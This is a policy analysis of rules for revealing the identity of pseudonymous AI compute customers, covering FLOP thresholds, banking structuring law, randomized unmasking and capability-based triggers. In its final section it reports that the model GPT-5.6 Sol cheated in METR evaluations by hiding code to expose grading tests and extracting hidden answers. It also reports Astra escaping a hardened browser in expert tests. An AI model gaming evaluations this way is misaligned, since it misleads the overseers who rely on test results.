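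American state laws use a higher number. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York and Illinois appear to have followed it. At the federal level, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October 2026 that Congress had yet to pass an AI law. The AI company's draft bill follows Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which would cover a developer only if it meets two tests:

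- it develops models that need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has twice criticized the proposed compute threshold. In October he asked whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier and warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he argued that smaller developers would struggle with costs that rich laboratories can absorb, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*,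 which also reports that leading models now take roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, about a hundred times the proposed threshold.

Sacks is right that 10²⁵ no longer marks the frontier. His complaint about small firms is weaker if the bill keeps the framework's second test, since a startup with neither large revenue nor a billion-dollar research budget would be exempt. But this defence doesn't carry over to a pseudonymous scheme, because the regulator can't look up K-4471's revenue without knowing who K-4471 is, and the provider knows the name but usually not how much the customer earns from AI. Sacks's objection would therefore apply in full to an unmasking trigger at 10²⁵ FLOP, unless customers declared their finances at sign-up and someone checked them.

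Another federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets its thresholds in dollars instead of FLOP. Two members of the House introduced it in July 2026, and it would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A provider could apply the cost test quite easily. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, Tarn's 23 million chip-hours would cost about $58 million. At that price, $100 million would buy about 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100 chips at 40% utilisation, and it would buy more each time a new chip made computation cheaper.

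### How many customers a fixed line would catch

The number of models above any fixed line grows every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how fast, using a database of notable AI models that the research group Epoch AI maintains. Their method has three steps:

1. They project the world's total AI compute, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their middle scenario. This is a weighted average of one estimate of 3.4 and another of 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower figure.
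2. They assume that training released models takes 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the next two years. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
3. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest.

The forecasts come from 1,000 runs of the model with varying assumptions. The table gives the middle result and, in brackets, the range that contained 90% of the runs. The first two columns of forecasts are running totals, and the last counts only new models in that year.

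| Year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

If a scheme reports training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP and reveals their developers at 10²⁶, these fixed thresholds would identify the developers of a growing share of reported models. Based on the middle forecasts, about 16% of models above the reporting threshold would also be above the second threshold at the end of 2025, and about 49% at the end of 2028.

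The same line would also become a worse guide to who is at the frontier. Suppose the purpose is to identify developers of models within a factor of ten of the largest. In 2025 the 10²⁶ line covers about 7 of 14 such models and no others. In 2028 it covers about 34 new models, of which about 15 fit the purpose, so its precision drops to roughly 44%, although it misses almost none of the developers it is meant to identify.

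These figures count models rather than the customers a trigger would unmask. A company that releases four models would be unmasked only once, and a company with its own data centers has no pseudonym to lose. However, a trigger would also catch runs that never lead to a released model. Overall, the number of customers unmasked is likely to be lower than the number of models, perhaps much lower, but it can't be calculated from the forecast.

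Kumar and Manning compared their forecasting model with the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell inside the 90% range. This is limited support, because they had fitted the model to data from the same years. The end of 2024 is a better check. The forecast gives 23 AI models above 10²⁵ FLOP and Epoch counted 24, though the size of that year's largest model was an input to the forecast. By April 2025 the count was about 30 above 10²⁵ and 2 above 10²⁶, on course for the forecast ranges at the end of that year. The figure of roughly 10²⁷ FLOP for leading models in late 2026 is also consistent with the forecast of zero to five models above 10²⁷ by then. None of these comparisons tests the middle of the 2026 range, which would require a fresh count. Kumar and Manning expect their middle estimates to be somewhat low, because the database leaves out less prominent models.

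### Does more compute mean more danger?

Critics doubt that large training runs are reliably the dangerous ones. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk, as Ansari (2026) reports in *Beyond Training*. Even the European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It uses a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to decide which models count as general-purpose, and exempts models that do only one narrow thing, such as predicting the weather. The exemption depends on developers telling the Commission what their models are for, because metering compute in a data center can't distinguish a weather model from a chatbot.

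A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective over time because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of this saving that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. It would take 10²⁵ FLOP in about two years at the low estimate, and in under seven months at the high one. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP would then miss it. Anthropic concedes that its own proposal has this weakness, and suggests that lawmakers might eventually want a threshold based on capabilities.

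No training threshold counts the compute a model uses after training, yet a finished model often does better if it can reason for longer or try a problem many times and pick the best answer. Ansari suggests that an ability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that works this way. That hundredfold gap is illustrative, not measured, but the direction is hard to dispute. Barnett finds it partly reassuring that if dangerous abilities need a great deal of compute after training, only large clusters may be able to supply it, and those are easier to watch.

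Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points but say compute is only a first filter. It is easy to measure, a regulator can know it before a model exists, and it narrows thousands of models to a few that deserve a closer look. Kumar and Manning cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler for this view, and Ansari also considers thresholds useful for screening but insufficient alone.

This argument supports the reporting level well but the unmasking level much less, because the pseudonymous report has already identified the large runs. The regulator knows from the first report that K-4471 is running something large. When Tarn passes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the regulator learns only that the run is going roughly to plan, which is little reason to open the file. Officials could take a closer look without a name by sending questions through the provider, and leave the file sealed until the answers gave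 them some cause for concern.

The case for a compute trigger is much stronger if the regulator only wants to know who can build the most powerful models. In that case, the regulator is looking for the ability to pay for and manage an enormous run, and it doesn't matter much whether the resulting model is dangerous.

### Fixed, indexed and relative levels

Customers can plan around a fixed threshold, but changing it takes political effort. The European Commission has had the power to adjust the EU threshold from the start, but Ansari notes that the AI Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically. He reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, experts and EU governments were pressing for an update in April 2026, and the Commission had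 not committed to one.

There are good arguments for both raising and lowering the threshold. As the number of large models grows, a regulator that wants to know who is at the frontier should raise it to avoid being overwhelmed. But more efficient training lets smaller runs produce the same dangerous abilities, so a regulator that wants to catch a particular ability should lower it. Estimates of the efficiency gain range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so nobody could say with much confidence how fast to lower it.

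An indexed level rises by a formula. Frontier training compute has grown about four- or fivefold a year, so the regulator might multiply the unmasking level by four every January. Starting at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, it would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ in 2027 and 4.8 × 10²⁶ in 2028. A customer could look up the figure years ahead. But if growth slowed, the level could rise too fast. If the largest training runs only doubled each year from 10²⁷ FLOP, the unmasking level would overtake them after about five years, and no run would reach it. A cost threshold like the $100 million one is also a kind of index, but it rises more slowly, because the amount of compute it corresponds to grows only as fast as computation gets cheaper.

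A relative threshold depends on the largest model so far. In Kumar and Manning's version, the regulator finds the largest existing model and, for the next three months, applies its rule to every new model at least a tenth that size. This is why the last column of their forecast stays at about 15 a year while the others climb. As a trigger, it would expose a fairly steady number of models, many of them probably from companies the regulator had already identified.

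The level rises with the size of the largest model so far, and it never falls. A customer can't know in advance exactly what the level will be, because a competitor may finish a larger model, but a run planned below the current level will stay below it. Tarn's run lasts from March to the end of April, and the level could rise during that time. If the largest model had taken 10²⁷ FLOP when Tarn booked its chips, the level was 10²⁶, and no competitor could lower it to Tarn's 3.3 × 10²⁵. A customer planning 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP should expect to lose its pseudonym, but might keep it if a competitor finishes a much larger model in time.

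The figures for the largest models are often outsiders' estimates, so a downward correction could still lower the level. The regulator could address this by fixing each customer's level, in chip-hours, on the day the customer books the chips, and allowing later changes only in the customer's favour. If the regulator used its own confidential reports instead, anyone could multiply the published level by ten and learn the size of the largest run, which its developer may have wanted to keep secret. Rounding the published level would hide the exact size but still reveal the approximate one.

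## Staying below a compute threshold

Tarn Labs planned a run of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the unmasking level of 3 × 10²⁵. If Tarn stops about five days early, at 2.99 × 10²⁵, it keeps its pseudonym and saves about $5 million in rent at the assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour. The model would probably be almost as good. A company that can manage 2.99 × 10²⁵ FLOP can also manage 3 × 10²⁵, but the regulator learns its name only if it reaches the higher figure.

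Any sharp line has this effect. The chance of unmasking jumps from zero to certainty at a single point, so a customer who expects to end up slightly above it has a strong reason to end up slightly below. Customers can do this in three broad ways:

- dividing the work between several accounts or providers, which is called structuring
- stopping short, as Tarn might
- relabelling the work as something the rule doesn't count

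Relabelling is a problem only if the rule has exclusions, such as one for safety tests. If the rule is meant to show who can build the most powerful models, any of the three methods defeats that purpose.

No compute customer has yet been subject to a threshold above which their identity is revealed, so the best comparison is with American banks, which have reported large cash transactions to the government for more than fifty years.

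### The $10,000 line

A US bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The report names the customer immediately, so it is closer to unmasking than to a pseudonymous report. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the system in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024).

The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. With adjustment, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. The number of reports filed each year grew from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation may have contributed to this growth, but software has also become better at spotting transactions that add up to more than $10,000. GAO calculated that indexing the threshold to inflation would have removed at least 90% of the reports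 in every year since 2014. Raising it to just $20,000 would have removed 65% of those filed in 2023.

Investigators open very few of these reports. Of the 167 million that banks and other businesses filed from 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% through the Treasury's search portal. During 2023, they opened less than 3% of the same reports, counting both the portal and the agencies' own systems. These figures are a rough measure of how many reports investigators read, because an investigator can read the main details in the search results without opening a report, and can open a report without reading it.

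A report that nobody has opened may still prove useful. Investigators mostly search the reports for the name of someone they already suspect, so a report from 2016 may first matter in 2025. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of agencies called the reports important to their work, and 76% thought a higher reporting threshold would make it harder to fight crime. Still, most of these customers are named in a government database that nobody has yet needed to consult about them. As more models cross a fixed compute threshold, it could similarly collect the names of developers nobody has needed to look up, though on a much smaller scale.

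The standard line had not moved by mid-September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that month that his department was working on higher thresholds that would take into account how long a bank had known its customer. (A compute scheme could do something similar, and two clerks would agree on the age of an account, but new companies would lose their pseudonyms sooner than established ones.)

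Recent changes have been local and in the other direction. In March 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects the reports, ordered certain money-transfer and check-cashing businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. It raised that figure to $1,000 in September 2025, according to Orrick's *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K* (2025). The current order runs until 1 March 2027 and covers parts of Texas and New Mexico. FinCEN also encourages these businesses to report customers who appear to split transactions to stay below $1,000, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). A lower threshold catches more people, but customers can still try to stay below it.

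### When avoidance became a crime

The original duty to report fell on banks, and a customer who kept every deposit small didn't clearly break any rule. In 1986 Congress made structuring an offence in itself. The following year the Treasury told banks to add up a customer's cash transactions within each business day.

Courts soon had to decide what a customer had to know to be guilty of the offence. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. According to Pomeroy-Murphy's summary of *Ratzlaf v. United States*, an employee told him about the reporting rules, and he then went to local banks and bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. He plainly meant to avoid a report, but the law punished people who "willfully" broke it, and he might not have known that avoiding a report was illegal.

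In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that prosecutors must prove a defendant charged with structuring knew his conduct was unlawful. One reason the majority gave was that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious", so a court can't assume that anyone who does it knows it is wrong. Ten of the 11 federal appeals courts that had previously considered the question had sided with the government, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported.

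Congress responded by deleting the word "willfully". Prosecutors now have to prove that the person structured transactions, knew that banks must report cash above $10,000, and intended to avoid the report. They don't have to prove that the person knew structuring was illegal or that the money came from a crime.

The change made lawful money an easy target. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could ask a court for a warrant to seize a bank account because its deposits looked structured, and in most cases its agents interviewed the owner only afterwards. The service's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reviewed a sample of seizures from 2012 to 2015 in TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). The money was lawful in about 91% of the sampled cases. The ABA Banking Journal (2017) gives the breakdown:

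| Source of the money | Share of sampled cases |
|---|---|
| Lawful, with no tax violation found | 83% |
| Lawful, but with a tax violation | 7.5% |
| Illegal source or illegal activity | 9.4% |

Owners in the 83% group lost $17.1 million across 231 cases. In 54 investigations the owners gave a realistic explanation for their deposits, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that the agents had considered it.

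According to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, the head of IRS criminal investigation replied that his agents had never broken the law and that the law does not distinguish between legal and illegal money. He described the statute fairly, but the seizure program's stated purpose was to disrupt criminal enterprises, and by that standard its precision was about 9%, or 17% if tax violations count. The IRS had already stopped pursuing lawful money for structuring alone in October 2014, unless there were exceptional circumstances. The number of investigations with such seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015.

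The sample covers only seizures, so it can't show what share of all people who structure are innocent. Some do have innocent reasons, though. Many bank staff told GAO that customers who feel uncomfortable giving personal details will cancel a large transaction or break it up. The bank may then have to file a suspicious activity report, which contains the customer's details and an account of the odd behaviour, so a customer who wanted privacy can end up with less of it. Honest compute customers would have the same privacy motive for staying below a threshold.

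Many police officials told GAO that the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions is useful partly because criminals' attempts to avoid it expose them. Banks flagged more than 900,000 instances of structuring, which means splitting up transactions to avoid reporting, in each year from 2019 to 2023. Similarly, two compute accounts with matching start dates and similar workloads might reveal a customer who is splitting a training run to stay below a compute threshold.

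A compute scheme could ban structuring and let a court punish it, but structuring is much harder to use as an automatic trigger because it depends on the developer's motive. Tarn might stop at 2.99 × 10²⁵ FLOP to hide its name or because the model had stopped improving, and two officials with the same billing records could disagree about the reason.

### Adding up related accounts

The regulator can avoid questions of intent by counting related accounts as one. If Tarn opens a second account and runs half its work there, the provider adds the two totals and compares the sum with the unmasking level.

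Splitting a training run is already harder than splitting a cash deposit. In a comment to the US Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) point out that frontier developers need large clusters of closely connected chips. At the time, a customer who wanted more than 512 chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. Compute customers would therefore probably divide their work less often than the bank evidence suggests, at least while training across separate clusters remains difficult. This difficulty matters less for customers who stop short of the threshold, since that requires no technical skill.

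Deciding which accounts are related is difficult. A rule can remain automatic if it relies on a fact in the escrowed record, for example that the same person owns at least 25% of both customers, because any two clerks would then reach the same answer. But an owner could avoid the rule by holding 24% or asking a friend to open the second account. The rule would also group otherwise unrelated companies. If an investment fund owned a quarter of four laboratories, and each trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the combined total of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cross the threshold and unmask all four.

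A broader test, such as whether two customers are "acting together", would handle these cases better, but someone would have to judge each one. Banks struggle even with a narrower rule, which requires them to add up cash transactions that they know are by or for the same person on the same day. Some of the banks GAO interviewed identify everyone who hands over cash, one starts at $500, and three large banks do so only above $10,000. Another large bank described reports listing more than 750 people and businesses. Some investigators complained that large combined reports mix unrelated transactions and make the money harder to follow.

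Fines could make this worse. Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) models a bank that watches transactions and a government that investigates some of the ones the bank reports. The bank can see how suspicious each transaction looks, but its reports don't fully convey this to the government. The government fines the bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering. A moderate fine encourages the bank to watch carefully. A very high one makes it report transactions that it finds only slightly suspicious, because an unnecessary report costs far less than the fine for a missed one.

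Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transactions, of which 10 are laundering, and the government can investigate 50. If the bank reports only its 50 most suspicious transactions, and these include 8 of the 10, the government catches 8. If the bank reports all 1,000, the government has to pick 50 at random and catches half of one on average. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism comes from Takáts's model. He proposes lower fines and a fee for each report.

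American politicians make a similar complaint. At a hearing in July 2026, the subcommittee chairman Warren Davidson said that enforcement drives banks to file "defensive" suspicious activity reports with no real use, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *National Security, Illicit Finance, and International Financial Institutions Subcommittee Reviews Financial Crimes*. The model fits these reports better than cash reports, because a bank must report $10,001 in cash. The low share of cash reports that investigators open is therefore weak evidence for the model.

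For compute, the model is a reason to be careful about who decides whether accounts are related. If a provider has to decide and faces a heavy fine for missing a link, it will tend to treat doubtful cases as related. Each doubtful link can push a harmless customer over the threshold for revealing its identity, and the provider bears little of the harm. A narrow ownership test that misses some evasion would probably be better than a broad one with large fines.

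Adding up a customer's compute across providers requires linking the different pseudonyms that providers give that customer. Egan and Heim consider cooperation between providers necessary to limit evasion, and want the government to explain how providers can share information without breaking competition law. In their later comment, Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the entries that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. A provider would learn only that a customer near the threshold was also using a lot of compute elsewhere. This protects the privacy of customers who appear on only one list, but it can't match two shell companies with different names unless the lists also contain their true owners.

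### Counting over a longer period

Combining a customer's activity across accounts doesn't help if the customer spreads the work over time. The bank rule covers a single business day, so a person who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Tuesday triggers no cash report. Prosecutors can pursue that person only for the offence of structuring, which depends on intent. A longer counting period would catch more of this behaviour without requiring proof of intent.

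Under a look-back rule, the provider adds up the compute a customer used over a set period, such as the previous 12 months, and releases the customer's name if the sum reaches the unmasking level. The sum is the same whoever calculates it. But a longer period also catches customers who steadily use a moderate amount of compute. The table shows how many H100 chips a customer would have to run continuously, at 40% utilisation, to reach 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP within the period.

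| Look-back period | Chips needed to reach the level |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 880,000 |
| 30 days | 29,000 |
| 90 days | 9,800 |
| 365 days | 2,400 |

A one-day period would be useless for compute. With a one-year period, a company that rented 2,400 chips to answer customers' questions would lose its pseudonym even if it had never trained a large model. A period of around 90 days would catch Tarn's 60-day run on its planned 16,000 chips but not this company, though Tarn could escape by pausing halfway for three months. Such a long pause would hurt a company a lot in a fast-moving field, which may discourage most of them.

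The provider could count only the jobs that belong to the same model. This would spare the company that answers questions, but the provider would have to rely on the customer's word or someone's judgement about which jobs those are.

### Unmasking at random

All these rules still have a sharp cutoff, which the regulator could remove by making the chance of unmasking rise gradually with size. Nobody seems to have proposed this for compute customers, so the following versions are only illustrations.

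In one version, the chance of unmasking rises from zero at 10²⁵ FLOP to 100% at 10²⁶, in proportion to the logarithm of the run's size. Tarn's planned run would face a 52% chance. Stopping at 2.99 × 10²⁵ would reduce that only to 48%, so Tarn would have much less reason to stop there. But if Tarn split the run equally between two accounts that nobody linked, the chance that at least one lost its pseudonym would fall to 39%. With four accounts, each would be below 10²⁵ and the chance would be zero.

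A different formula makes splitting pointless:

*p(C) = 1 − 2^(−C/H)*

Here *p(C)* is the chance of unmasking a customer who uses *C* FLOP, and *H* is the amount at which the chance is one half. If the customer divides the work into parts *A* and *B*, with a separate draw for each, the chance that both stay hidden is

*2^(−A/H) × 2^(−B/H) = 2^(−(A+B)/H)*

This is the same as for the undivided run. The next table sets *H* at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and compares the three rules.

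| What the customer does | Sharp line | Logarithmic rule | Split-proof rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one account | 100% | 52% | 53% |
| Stops at 2.99 × 10²⁵ | 0% | 48% | 50% |
| Divides 3.3 × 10²⁵ between two accounts | 0% | 39% | 53% |
| Runs only 10²⁴ FLOP | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The split-proof rule also works across providers without linking pseudonyms, and the provider could make a random draw each week based on that week's compute without changing the overall chance of exposure. But if 1,000 customers each used 10²⁴ FLOP, the rule would expose about 23 of them, although none had trained a large model. Exempting small customers would bring back a threshold that developers could stay below by splitting their training runs across accounts.

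The random rules also miss about half of the customers of Tarn's size. That might be acceptable if the regulator only wanted to discourage evasion or inspect a sample, but not if it needed to know every company able to build the most powerful models. Companies may also resent losing their pseudonym at random while a competitor with an identical run keeps its own.

A lottery can still be automatic. The regulator could combine each customer's code with a random number that an independent body publishes after the provider has recorded the compute. Any official running the draw would then get the same result, and none could choose whom to expose. If officials ran the draw privately, a customer could not tell whether it had been picked at random or targeted.

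### Watching use below the line

Heim and Egan recommend that the government also monitor compute that falls below a threshold. Providers would report every six months how much they had contracted to each region of the world. A sharp rise in small contracts from one country could mean that developers there were splitting up large projects or renting chips for minor tasks to free their own for training. It could also reflect ordinary growth, since AI compute is increasing several-fold a year.

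These totals don't identify anyone, so they carry little risk for customers. A pseudonymous scheme could provide more precise data. The regulator already receives a report on every run above 10²⁵ FLOP, so it can count how many end just below the unmasking level of 3 × 10²⁵. If runs cluster at 2.9 × 10²⁵ and few fall between 3 and 4 × 10²⁵, customers are probably limiting their runs to avoid being unmasked. This method would not detect customers who stay below 10²⁵, because the regulator receives no reports on runs that small.

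Heim and Egan also want providers to have internal warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of a threshold, so that they can check the customer's identity in time. Tarn's run would set these off after about four weeks and just over six weeks. In an escrow scheme, the provider should already have checked Tarn's identity at sign-up, but the warnings would let it confirm that the details in the sealed file were still correct. Telling Tarn about the warnings would also remind it to stop before reaching the threshold.

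This monitoring doesn't justify opening any particular file, because a run at 2.9 × 10²⁵ may have ended there for ordinary reasons. The regulator could use it to change the unmasking level, lengthen the look-back period or narrow an exclusion that customers were abusing. People would have to use judgement to make these changes, but about the rule for future runs rather than about Tarn.

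## A finding that the model has dangerous capabilities

Chip-hours show how large K-4471's run was, but not what its model can do. A capability trigger tries to deal with this directly, by opening the customer's file when an authorised body records a dangerous ability:

*unmask when finder F records that model M, from the reported run, has reached level L*

The rule has to define M, L and F. M has to be one specific saved version of the model, because a run produces many, and a version with safety training may refuse a request that an earlier version would carry out. L could be a score on a named test or a broader verdict that the model is dangerous. F has to be able to examine the model and willing to report bad news.

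### Who could make the finding

The draft US rule of January 2024 covered models whose capabilities could help with cyberattacks. Lu (2025) objects in *Compute Monitoring* that the rule did not indicate how anyone would determine those capabilities, or who would do it. The Commerce Department left the technical conditions for later, and if these had turned out to be model size and FLOP, the capability test would in effect have been a compute threshold. There are four plausible candidates for who could determine a model's capabilities.

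| Possible finder | What it can examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | Every version of the model, the training data, all test results | It loses its pseudonym if it finds something |
| An outside evaluator | Whatever the customer agrees to share | The customer can limit access and perhaps publication |
| A government institute | Whatever a law or agreement provides, plus secret information about weapons | Its staff may learn who the customer is |
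| The compute provider | Chips, hours and load, but not normally the model | It would have to break its privacy promises |

The provider is the weakest candidate. Lu notes that customers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google can encrypt their data with keys that the provider doesn't hold. She argues that a US law forcing providers to inspect customers' data could be an unconstitutional search, and that forcing them to report subjective assessments could violate their freedom of speech. She sees much less of a problem with requiring them to report objective figures such as the length of a run.

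An outside evaluator can see a lot if the customer cooperates. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails), the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on confidential information. It tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

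Without the developer's cooperation, an evaluator usually has to wait for the model's release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, and the other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen that were already public. METR takes no payment for this work. A firm hired by Tarn Labs might be less independent if it hoped to keep Tarn Labs as a client.

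A government institute could have stronger powers than private testers, and it knows things they don't. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concedes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. But the institute's testers are close to the regulator, and they could easily work out who K-4471 is after a month of exchanging messages with Tarn's engineers. The model might also give Tarn's name if a tester asked who made it.

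Any outside tester also needs to know that it has the right model, because Tarn could submit a weaker one. A digital fingerprint of the model file can prove that the tested file is the one Tarn later releases, but not that it came from the run the provider reported.

### From test scores to levels

Developers already sort their own models by danger, so a regulator might simply borrow their levels. OpenAI's framework tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" in one of them if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat without precedent. The process has four steps:

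1. OpenAI runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a level.
2. Staff compile the results, with notes on how far to trust them, and send them to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders.
3. The group decides that the model has reached the level or has not, or asks for a deeper study, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory work.
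4. The group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee.

Only comparing a score with its indicative threshold would pass the two-officials test. The framework describes the decision about the level as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and a different committee could reasonably decide differently.

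OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU law, adds that a low score on some tests shows that a model hasn't reached a capability level, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. A trigger that fired on a high score in such a test would reveal customers' identities without proof that their models had reached the level.

The two OpenAI documents use different scales. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer document sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI can also change the levels at any time. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. If Tarn's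 file opened when Tarn's own policy classed a model as "Critical", Tarn could protect its pseudonym by editing the policy. The regulator would have to write its own definition or name a fixed version of someone else's.

Anthropic's policy has moved further from rules that a clerk could apply. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version defined capability levels, set the safeguards each one required, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Applying the levels still took judgement. For example, a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release under the ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the version effective from July, the main chapters of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover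 a safety roadmap, Risk Reports and governance, and the notes on safety levels are in an appendix. Anthropic announced in April that a trust that helps to govern the company can request outside review of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The new approach may well lead to better decisions about risk, but a reasoned report is harder to use as a trigger than a capability level.

### Which statement about Astra was the finding?

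A developer may reach a finding over weeks rather than at a single moment. OpenAI took almost four weeks to reach one about GPT-6 Astra, a model it was still developing.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position on Astra's cyber abilities |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" the Critical level |
| 18 August | It has "preliminary evidence" that Astra may be at the Critical level |
| 1 September | It believes that Astra meets the Critical threshold, and designates it |

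OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company reached its first conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called this a "designation", a word a clerk could easily take to mean OpenAI had assigned the level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still used cautious wording eleven days later. Only OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the model meets the threshold.

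The September statement is the finding, if a finding means that the responsible body has decided that the model is at the level. The August statement was about the state of the evidence, but it still led OpenAI to tighten security around Astra and pause internal work that didn't meet the stricter controls. Under the company's framework, work on safeguards starts when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision.

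A regulator could require unmasking after either statement, and in Astra's case the earlier one would have triggered it 25 days sooner. The earlier trigger gives more warning but also applies to models that later turn out to be less dangerous. Astra wasn't one of those, but a single case is little evidence of how often that would happen.

OpenAI's evidence also shows why it didn't rely on one score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and used two flaws nobody had reported before. In expert-led tests, it then broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.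 A trigger set at 90% on ExploitBench would have fired on the first score, when Astra could still have been largely recalling answers from its training.

These results came from a version with special access to cyber functions that most users wouldn't get. A rule based only on tests of the ordinary public version might have missed the ability altogether.

### Would a 24-hour trigger have fired?

METR usually measures a model by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Suppose a regulator unmasked every customer whose model had a time horizon of at least 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol shows how this seemingly precise rule could go wrong.

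During METR's software tasks, Sol often cheated. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

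| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Does a 24-hour trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given | Yes |

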